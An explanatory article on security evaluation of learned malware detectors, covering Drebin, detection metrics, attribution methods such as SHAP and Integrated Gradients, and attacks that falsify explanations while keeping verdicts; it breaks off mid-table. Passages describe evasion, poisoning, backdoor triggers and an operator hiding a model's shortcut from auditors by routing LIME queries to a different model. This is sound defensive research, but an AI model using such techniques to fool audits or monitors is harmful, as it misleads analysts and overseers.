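# Security evaluation of learned malware detectors: testing explanations as well as predictions

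## What a learned malware detector reports and how explanations are computed

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for instance by stealing their data or sending text messages at their expense. Security companies long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write by hand for programs they have already examined. Developers of a learned malware detector instead train a model on a large collection of malicious and benign files. The model then gives each new file a maliciousness score, and the detector labels the file malicious if the score exceeds a threshold.

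Many detectors also output an explanation, which is what the system gives as the reason for its verdict, most often a list of features with relevance scores. *Position* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2024) gives the example of an Android app in which SEND_SMS contributes 0.8 to the malicious verdict and UrlConnect() contributes 0.2. Analysts read such lists to work out why a file was suspicious, and developers read them to find the causes of a model's mistakes. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, includes attackers among the readers. Attackers can also falsify explanations. A security evaluation measures how well a system withstands attackers, so it has reason to cover explanations as well as verdicts.

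### One app, from file to explanation

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector for Android phones that is simple enough to follow by hand. One family of malware it can be applied to is GoldDream, Trojans that monitor a phone, record information from incoming text messages and send the data to an outside server. Given a GoldDream app, Drebin reads the disassembled program code and the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares what it needs. The manifest lists the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages that can trigger it (called "intents"). The code shows the calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, other calls that are common in malware, and every network address in the program. This analysis is static, meaning that Drebin never runs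 the app, so it can miss obfuscated code and code that the app loads later.

Each distinct string in these eight sets is one feature. The data of Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues held about 545,000 of them, so the app becomes a row of 545,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature it contains. The model is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Training leaves one weight $w_s$ for each feature $s$, and the score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

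$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

The verdict is "malicious" if $f(x)$ exceeds the threshold $t$, and "benign" otherwise. These features contributed most to the scores of GoldDream apps, on average over the family:

| Feature | Where it comes from | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sendSMS | suspicious API calls | 1.07 |
| lebar.gicp.net | network addresses | 0.93 |
| DELETE_PACKAGES | requested permissions | 0.58 |
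| SMS_RECEIVED | intents | 0.56 |
| getSubscriberId | suspicious API calls | 0.53 |

An API call is a request from the app to a function of the operating system. The five weights add up to 3.67, and the app's remaining features raise or lower that total.

To explain a detection, Drebin takes the $k$ largest weights from the same sum and puts each into a sentence template. The top two features become "App uses suspicious API call sendSMS" and "Communication with host lebar.gicp.net". The GoldDream sample that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues show requests 16 permissions at installation. Many users ignore such lists, and a few sentences like these are much easier to act on. Drebin is unusually easy to explain because its explanations use the same weights that the model adds up.

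A neural network has no such list of weights to read off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt a detector that feeds Drebin's features into a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. In this network, each feature affects the score through many neurons, so a separate procedure has to estimate how much each feature mattered.

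### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Comparing verdicts with the true labels gives four counts: true positives (TP, malicious files the detector flags), false negatives (FN, malicious files it passes), false positives (FP, benign files it flags) and true negatives (TN, benign files it passes). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- True positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious files that the detector flags.
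- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign files that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall both are.
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all files.

Raising the threshold generally lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so neither means much without the other. Drebin's main result was a true positive rate of 94% at a false positive rate of 1%. That result comes from apps from 2010 to 2012, split randomly into training and test data, so it doesn't show how well Drebin would detect malware today.

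Accuracy is the measure that misleads most easily. Suppose a scanner receives 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Compare it with a program that calls every file benign:

| | Detector | "Everything is benign" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious files caught | 950 | 0 |
| False alarms | 999 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.895% | 99.9% |
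| Recall | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 48.7% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.644 | 0 |

The detector is less accurate than a program that never raises an alarm, because 99.9% of the files are benign and accuracy depends almost entirely on results for those files. Its precision is also below 50%, meaning that slightly more than half of its alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags only one benign file in a thousand.

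Overlooking that effect is the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one malicious item for every 100 benign ones, where a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. Drebin's operating point would do worse on the million files above, with 940 detections against 9,990 false alarms, a precision of 8.6%. The Drebin paper considered a 1% false positive rate acceptable because an average user had only a few dozen apps installed. That is reasonable for one phone, but it would not be for an app store that screens a million uploads.

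Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of malware in the test files. The detector with 95% true positives and 0.1% false positives has a precision of 48.7% in the table, but the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% on equal numbers of malicious and benign files. Reports of precision should therefore include the share of malware in the test.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues also showed that a detector can get worse with little change in accuracy. They trained a linear model on Drebin's features twice, using the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play but a different set of 1,000 malicious apps each time. When the malware came from Chinese app markets, accuracy was 0.994 and recall was 0.964. When the malware, like the benign apps, came from Google Play, accuracy fell to 0.980 and recall to 0.846. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that pointed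 most strongly to a benign verdict, so the model had partly learned which market an app came from. Misleading measures and the base-rate fallacy are two of the ten pitfalls they describe, and poor choices of measure affected, at least in part, more than half of the 30 security papers they reviewed. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, still recommends reading their list before designing an experiment.

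### Four ways to compute an attribution

Someone found the play.google.com shortcut by looking at which features the model used. Counting right and wrong verdicts would not have exposed it. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues complain that evaluations of learned detectors generally report how many samples the model gets right or wrong but neglect how and why.

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the score. Features with positive numbers support the verdict, and those with negative numbers count against it. Drebin uses the model's own weights as attributions. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which are applied after training. They are all local, meaning that they explain the score of one file rather than the model's general behaviour.

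The gradient of a score, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how fast the score changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced it as an explanation for image classifiers, starting from the linear model. The weights of a linear model show how much each input matters, and the gradient gives the weights of the best linear approximation to a complicated model near a given input. It takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields all the values. Its main defect is that it can miss a feature's contribution where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the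 only feature gets no credit for the rise. The gradient is also an awkward fit for malware features, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and an app either has a permission or does not.

Integrated Gradients is the repair that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a row of zeros for an app. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, accumulates the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

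$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the path crosses the slope before it reaches the plateau, and the feature receives the full contribution of 1. In general, the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that meets certain reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note these in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and offer four new sets of requirements that do single out the method within a class of methods. The contributions depend on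 the baseline, and these results do not determine which baseline to use.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by experiment. The procedure takes the features present in the input, switches off a random selection of them, asks the model for a score, and repeats this some thousands of times. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs $z$ that stay close to the original $x$. In symbols it minimises

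$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance, under the condition that $g$ uses at most $K$ features. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about the limit of this: if the model bends sharply even near the input, no linear $g$ will imitate it well. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same file can also give different lists. And for malware, many of the altered inputs will be feature combinations that no working app has, so part of the fit rests on scores for programs that could not exist.

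SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The players here are the features and the payout is the score. Imagine revealing the features of an app one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a feature's step can depend on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

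$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add these up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions account for the whole score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when its effect grows. Exact calculation is impractical for most models, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets. They therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the fit recovers Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP usually treats features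 as independent, although an app's permissions are plainly not independent of the calls that need them.

For a linear score with independent features the whole formula collapses to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$: the weight times the gap between the feature's value and its average value $\bar{x}_i$ in the background data. Here is an invented app with three features, all present, so that every $x_i$ is 1:

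| Feature | Weight | Average value | SHAP | Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends text messages | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reads the subscriber identity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Contains a popular game library | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Sum | | | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The app scores 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. The average app scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5. The SHAP contributions add up to 2.0, exactly the difference. (Lundberg and Lee's printed formula for linear models starts from the model's constant term, but the sum comes out right only from the average score, which is how they define the starting point elsewhere in the paper.)

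Both columns of contributions are correct, but they rank the features differently. By size, the game library is the least important feature under SHAP and the second most important under Integrated Gradients, because SHAP compares this app with the average app and Integrated Gradients, with this baseline, compares it with an app that has no features. The choice of comparison also affects how absent features are treated. If the app lacked the game library, SHAP would assign its absence a contribution of −1.5 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.9 towards a malicious verdict, while Drebin's own sum has no entry for absent features.

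Two explanation methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the input with value 1, which limits the result, while the Shapley rule splits the score equally. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". An analyst therefore cannot infer tampering just because two explanations disagree.

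### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to alter the model's output. A perturbation budget limits the size of that change. For features that are 0 or 1, the natural budget is the maximum number of features the attacker may add or remove, such as ten. Evaluations should report the budget with their results, since almost any detector fails against an attacker who may change any number of features.

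Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may have query access, which means being able to submit files and see the results. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the features but not the trained weights. Researchers use the same terms for explanation methods. Gradients and Integrated Gradients are white-box methods because they need the model's parameters, while LIME and Kernel SHAP are black-box methods.

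In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious file so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data usually has to alter that data so that the model learns the trigger, and later add the trigger to the malicious file. Vassilev and colleagues cite evasion and poisoning attacks on malware classifiers, including classifiers for Android apps.

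The phrase "security evaluation" got its present meaning for classifiers largely from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014). Ordinary testing holds back part of the collected data and assumes that future data will look the same. An attacker who studies the classifier to evade it breaks that assumption. Biggio, Fumera and Roli instead proposed a what-if analysis in which the designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, derives the attacker's best strategy, simulates it, and measures performance again as the attack grows stronger.

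Their first example was spam filtering. They trained eight linear filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000, and without an attack the eight performed almost alike. They then let a white-box attacker add or disguise a growing number of words in each spam message. All eight filters failed completely once the attacker had added or disguised 30 to 50 words, but they declined at very different rates. One of them, a logistic regression model with 20,000 word features, did best at every strength of attack, although ordinary testing had given no reason to prefer it.

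In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues applied the idea to poisoning by comparing two settings of an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The setting that followed individual training examples more closely performed slightly better on clean data, but did worse than the smoother setting once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The smoother setting's performance barely changed until that share passed 30%.

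## Why tests of predictions alone are not enough

Biggio, Fumera and Roli judged their spam filters and intrusion detector by verdicts alone. The argument for also testing explanations under attack is that people and programs act on them, and an explanation can change while the verdict stays the same. A test that records only verdicts cannot detect that change.

An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. The SHAP contributions of the invented app with three features added up to 2.0, and sending text messages contributed most to the malicious verdict. Contributions of 0.1 for sending text messages, 0.2 for reading the subscriber identity and 1.7 for the game library have the same total, but would lead an analyst to blame the game library. The total can also change without changing the verdict, as long as the score stays above the threshold.

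Suppose the scanner catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attack replaces the top feature in all 950 explanations without changing any verdict (a prediction-preserving attack). Recall stays at 95%, and precision, F1 and accuracy don't change either.

### Who acts on explanations

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) triage alerts, deciding which ones need a response. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which 62% get no attention. An explanation can influence whether an analyst takes up an alert and what the analyst does next. Drebin's explanation of a GoldDream app names the server lebar.gicp.net, which an analyst can block and look for in the traffic of other phones. If the explanation named a harmless advertising server instead, the verdict would still be right, but the analyst would block the wrong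 address.

Developers use explanations for debugging, as with the play.google.com shortcut. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, interviewed three people who help maintain a malware classifier inside a large organisation. Maintainers look for wrong predictions and borderline cases, work out whether each file is malicious, and add the useful ones to the training data. A false explanation at that stage could hide a shortcut or lead a maintainer to correct something that wasn't wrong, and the mistake would carry over into the next version of the model.

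A developer can't tell from a detector's high accuracy whether an explanation of it is right. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, trained a neural network to detect malicious PDF files and reached an F1 of 98.66%. They then applied six explanation methods, which gave considerably different lists of the ten most relevant features. A malware expert with ten years of experience would accept only a list that put the average position of images in the file first, and only two of the six methods did so. The expert also asked whether the inconsistency came from the model or from the explanation method. This is one person's opinion, but the question is fair, and a developer can't answer it from the F1 score.

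Some defences check explanations automatically. PASA, which Bhusal and colleagues also developed, tries to catch inputs that an attacker has manipulated. It adds noise to each input, measures how much the prediction and the Integrated Gradients attribution change, and rejects the input if either change is abnormal compared with ordinary inputs. Bhusal and colleagues then tried an attack that also manipulated the attribution. The forgery only partly succeeded, with an overlap of 43%, but PASA's AUC fell by 25–30%. (AUC measures how well a detector separates two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) PASA still did better than the methods they compared it with. The datasets they name contain images, not malware, but the result shows that an attacker who can falsify attributions can weaken a defence that depends on them.

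### An experiment that measured both outputs

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) measures how robust both verdicts and explanations are to attack. Its classifiers detect phishing pages and malicious network traffic, not malware. The phishing dataset has 10,000 samples, half of them phishing, each with 48 features of the web address and page. The other three datasets, UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, contain records of network connections with 43, 10 and 83 features respectively.

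They tested a small neural network on the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, and tested two models made of decision trees, Random Forest and XGBoost, on all four datasets. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Random Forest averages the answers of many separately trained trees, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

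Rajhans and Khawarey rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. The attacker could shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, which rose from 0 to 0.30 over ten evenly spaced budgets. All five attacks tried to cause wrong verdicts:

- FGSM, a white-box attack on the neural network, takes a single full-size step in the direction that the gradient indicates.
- PGD, also a white-box attack on the neural network, takes ten smaller steps.
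- ZOO, a black-box attack on the tree models, estimates the gradient by nudging features and observing how the model's error changes.
- Square Attack, also black-box, tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error.
- HopSkipJump, the third black-box attack, sees only the verdicts and searches for the boundary between the two classes.

The Robustness Index is the average accuracy over all budgets up to the largest:

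$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

For explanations, they computed the SHAP values of each input before and after the attack. The drift of a feature is the average absolute change in its SHAP value, and $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ is the mean drift of all features at budget $\varepsilon$. The Explainability Stability Index is

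$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

Higher is meant to be better for both. These are the results for the tree models, with the ESI computed on inputs that ZOO had altered:

| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
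| Phishing | Random Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
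| HIKARI-2021 | Random Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.949 instead of 0.806 for Random Forest on UNSW-NB15 under ZOO, so small differences between cells shouldn't carry much weight.)

### A weak attack flatters a model

On the phishing data, XGBoost has an accuracy of 0.980 under the ZOO attack, nearly the same as with no attack. Its accuracy falls to 0.362 under Square Attack, which is worse than guessing.

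ZOO fails here because it relies on estimated gradients, and XGBoost's score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Each tree gives the same answer to every input that takes the same path through its questions, so a small change to the input usually leaves the score unchanged. ZOO then estimates a gradient of zero and moves in an effectively random direction. On the phishing data, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the index. Square Attack avoids this problem because it uses no gradient.

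Someone who tested only with ZOO would choose XGBoost over Random Forest for phishing, but the results under Square Attack favour Random Forest. They would also wrongly conclude that a defence had done slight harm. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. The gap in XGBoost's index between the two attacks is the most solid result in the paper. Over five runs with different random seeds, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

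A bad setting can also turn a strong attack into a weak one. PGD should do more damage than FGSM, because it refines the same idea over several steps. Yet the neural network on UNSW-NB15 scored 0.761 under PGD with steps of 0.01, and only 0.713 under FGSM. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by 0.10 at most, so PGD could never use more than a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05 the index fell to 0.679, and PGD was the stronger attack again. (The paper explains the anomaly differently, but its explanation treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30.)

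Rajhans and Khawarey recommend using the strongest available attack for the headline figure. The same reasoning applies to explanations, because if they barely change under an attack, the attack may have been weak.

### What the stability index leaves out

ZOO hardly changed XGBoost's predictions on the phishing data, but it did change the SHAP values. This finding is central to the argument for testing explanations as well as predictions. Rajhans and Khawarey also conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile than Random Forest's, based on ESI values of 0.111 for XGBoost and 0.287 for Random Forest, but the index only weakly supports that conclusion.

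The trouble is that the formula divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, which removes the size of the drift. Here are three invented models, each with its drift at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Drift | ESI |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 |
| 0, 100, 200, 300 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.17 |

The middle model's explanations drift a hundred times as far as the first model's, but the two models get the same score. The last model scores worst even though its explanations hardly drift, because the little drift it has comes early. If a model's explanations never drifted, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no score.

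An ESI of 0.111 means that XGBoost's drift, averaged over the budgets, was 89% of its drift at the largest budget. For Random Forest, it was 71%. XGBoost approached its maximum at smaller budgets, but the index does not measure which model's maximum was larger. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scores 0.056. That is the lowest possible score with ten evenly spaced budgets, unless drift shrinks again as the budget grows. A model gets this score by reaching its full drift at the smallest budget, however small that drift is.

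Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index is relative. For example, when they recomputed it on HIKARI-2021 with Square Attack, XGBoost scored 0.176 and Random Forest 0.093, so XGBoost now looked more stable. But its SHAP values had shifted about ten times as much, by 0.063 to 0.101 per feature, compared with 0.008 to 0.010 for Random Forest. That ratio is hard to interpret, because XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds, which have no upper limit, while Random Forest's are in probabilities.

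The ranking of the two models is also less certain than a single run suggests. Over five seeds, Random Forest's lead in ESI on the phishing data averaged 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.087, and the model was ahead in four of the five runs. On NF-ToN-IoT, the average lead was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.082, which is noise. Random Forest led in all five runs only on UNSW-NB15.

Some drift is unavoidable when an attack succeeds. SHAP contributions must account for the whole score, so at least one of them must change whenever the attack changes the score. Square Attack overturns many verdicts, so the drift it causes combines this unavoidable change with the more worrying case of a correct alarm with a misleading reason. A cleaner test would measure drift only on inputs whose verdict did not change. It would also report top-k overlap, the share of the k most relevant features that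 remain in the top k after the attack, because analysts see that list. Rajhans and Khawarey measured accuracy and drift on separate samples of the test data and don't report top-k overlap. Their result shows that explanations changed, but not whether an analyst would have noticed a different reason.

None of the five attacks aimed at the explanation, so the drift was a by-product, and an attacker who set out to falsify the explanation would probably get further. But the attacks also made changes that real attackers could not. The phishing features take only two or three values, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations produces values that no web page has. In traffic records, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, and the attacks ignored such constraints. A malware author must also ensure that the altered program still runs. Rajhans and Khawarey list malware classification among the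 tasks they did not cover, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to it. However, other researchers have falsified explanations in Android malware detection by tampering with the model or its training data.

### Is a false explanation harmless if the verdict is right?

If a detector deletes files automatically and nobody reads its explanations, its job is only to catch malware, and a wrong reason for a correct detection does little harm.

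Testing predictions alone is no longer enough when a person has to decide whether to believe the verdict. Only about half of the example scanner's alarms were right, so an analyst needs more than the verdict to tell true alarms from false ones. The explanation is one thing the analyst can use.

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people who design, manage or use security classification tools. The interviews took place from late 2021 to September 2022, before language-model assistants were common in such work. Ten participants saw explanations as a way to check whether the model was right, and nine as a way to understand the attack. One worried that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. The attack would then succeed even though the detector had classified it correctly.

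Another participant didn't know anyone "who doesn't investigate before reacting". Investigating offers some protection because it can turn up evidence that the attacker couldn't falsify. But a false explanation can misdirect the investigation, and participants also worried about wasting analysts' limited time. One participant told Mink and colleagues that a general explanation was fairly safe to give, but that specific advice on what to do was risky.

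In debugging, a correct verdict is no comfort at all: the model with the play.google.com shortcut was right about most apps.

### Do analysts read explanations?

A harder objection to answer is that analysts ignore explanations, so an attacker gains nothing by falsifying them. The best evidence for it comes from malware detection. Nyre-Yu and colleagues added SHAP explanations to a working system that flagged malicious PDF files and macros, and recorded what a team of eleven analysts did for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for closer investigation. They opened the older explanations for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new ones for two of the eight promoted after it. The new explanations did not improve the accuracy of their decisions.

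Seventeen cases are too few to estimate how often analysts read explanations, and the tool had practical problems. It ran in a separate program from the one where analysts recorded their conclusions, and some analysts had missed the training session. The researchers attribute the result only partly to bad design. The analysts also trusted the classifier already, had other evidence that was easier to use, and didn't see it as their job to check the model's reasoning.

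The interviews in *Too Much to Trust?* partly support this. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. The interviewees rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions in real time, and one reported ignoring lengthy explanations during triage. They preferred something brief, such as the known malicious domain that triggered the alert, along with the next step to take. But participants were also willing to accept the output of a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. These are self-reports, not measurements of behavior. If they are accurate, one plausible item at the top of a list of features could be enough for an attacker to persuade an analyst.

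Rajhans (2026), who co-wrote the phishing and traffic study, did measure behaviour in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. In the experiment, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, with four styles of explanation. When participants saw only the model's confidence, they changed their initial decision in 12% of cases and were right in 65%. When they could also open a written reason, they changed it in 23% of cases and were right in 82%. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't be used to measure how much explanations help overall, and none of the four styles was a plain list of feature scores. Participants did, however, revise decisions after reading an explanation, and novices tended to trust fluent text too much.

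Fluent text is now a larger part of a security analyst's job. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites earlier research on 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months. They mainly wanted help with writing and with interpreting low-level data, and kept the decisions for themselves. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and found a similar reluctance to hand over decisions, with most rejecting language models for detection and incident analysis. But as practitioners delegated more, their worry shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied too much on the model.

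These studies concern language-model assistants, not attributions, but the two can be combined. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, suggests using language models to translate feature attributions into language that suits analysts. An analyst could then act on text based on SHAP values without seeing the values themselves.

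Some evidence on whether readers would notice a wrong explanation comes from medicine. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased predictions with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The fall reflects the predictions and explanations together, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused it. Malware analysts may also respond differently from clinicians.

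None of the security studies above gave analysts explanations that an attacker had falsified, so the studies don't measure how often such an attack would change a triage decision. User studies of any kind are scarce in this field. Nadeem and colleagues found them in only 14% of cases, although 58% of the work they reviewed aimed to support model users. The objection is weaker outside triage. The model maintainers in the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues were more interested than the analysts in checking the classifier's outputs, and a program like PASA reads the attribution of every input it screens.

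## Choosing which attackers and aims to test

To find out whether an attacker can falsify an explanation, a tester has to attack the explanation directly. None of the five attacks in the phishing and traffic study did this. The tester must first decide what the attacker can change and what result the attacker wants. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, classifies attacks along these lines.

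### What the attacker can change

Noppel distinguishes four powers: changing the input, the training data, the model or the whole system.

Malware authors write the file, so they can always change the detector's input. A perturbation budget limits how much they can change, but there are other limits. An attacker may need a single change that works on every file, may control only some of the features, or may be able to move features in only one direction. The last limit is realistic for malware. Adding a network address doesn't break an Android app, but a Trojan that sends text messages stops working without the permission to send them. In Drebin's row of zeros and ones, this attacker can turn many zeros into ones but few ones into zeros.

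A data supplier can change the training data. Malware authors may be able to as well, since developers train on files collected from outside. Noppel found little research on falsifying explanations through poisoned data alone. One early attack had to surround each target with poisoned samples, which was inefficient and affected only a few files. Testers therefore have few ready-made attacks of this kind, and withstanding them is only weak evidence that a system is secure.

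A supplier can alter a model before selling it or replace one already in use. The altered model must still pass the buyer's checks, and Noppel defines two. A model is $\epsilon$-accurate if its accuracy is at most $\epsilon$ below that of an honestly trained reference model. It is $\epsilon$-agreeing if the two models give different verdicts on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Suppose each model is right on 950 of 1,000 files, but they make their 50 mistakes on different files. Their accuracy is identical, so a buyer who compares only accuracy would not notice that they disagree on 100 files, or 10%.

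An operator who controls the whole system can compute the explanation from a different model than the one that produces the verdict. Suppose the operator's detector relies on the play.google.com shortcut and faces an audit. The operator's software can recognise many of LIME's altered inputs, because no working app looks like them, and send them to a model that doesn't rely on the shortcut. Real files still go to the original model, so their verdicts don't change. But this power doesn't include the other three, because the operator can't alter data that somebody else trains on.

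An attacker with any of these powers can have white-box or black-box knowledge. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tie knowledge to people's roles. A model developer has white-box access, an auditor has grey-box or black-box access, and an ordinary user has black-box access. They study six attacks that change the explanation but keep the verdict, and they list the auditor as the attacker in four. Those labels are doubtful. One of the four attacks fine-tunes the model's weights, which they themselves describe as something a developer does. Another hides a model's bias from the people inspecting it, which the party under audit has a motive to do. Recording what the attacker can change is safer than relying on a job title.

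### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to alter, preserve, or ignore each of the verdict and the explanation, which makes nine combinations. Five of them count as attacks because they involve altering the verdict, the explanation, or both.

| Attack type | Verdict | Explanation | Example | Who could carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-only | Altered | Ignored | A Trojan passes as benign, and nobody reads explanations of benign verdicts | Malware author, data supplier |
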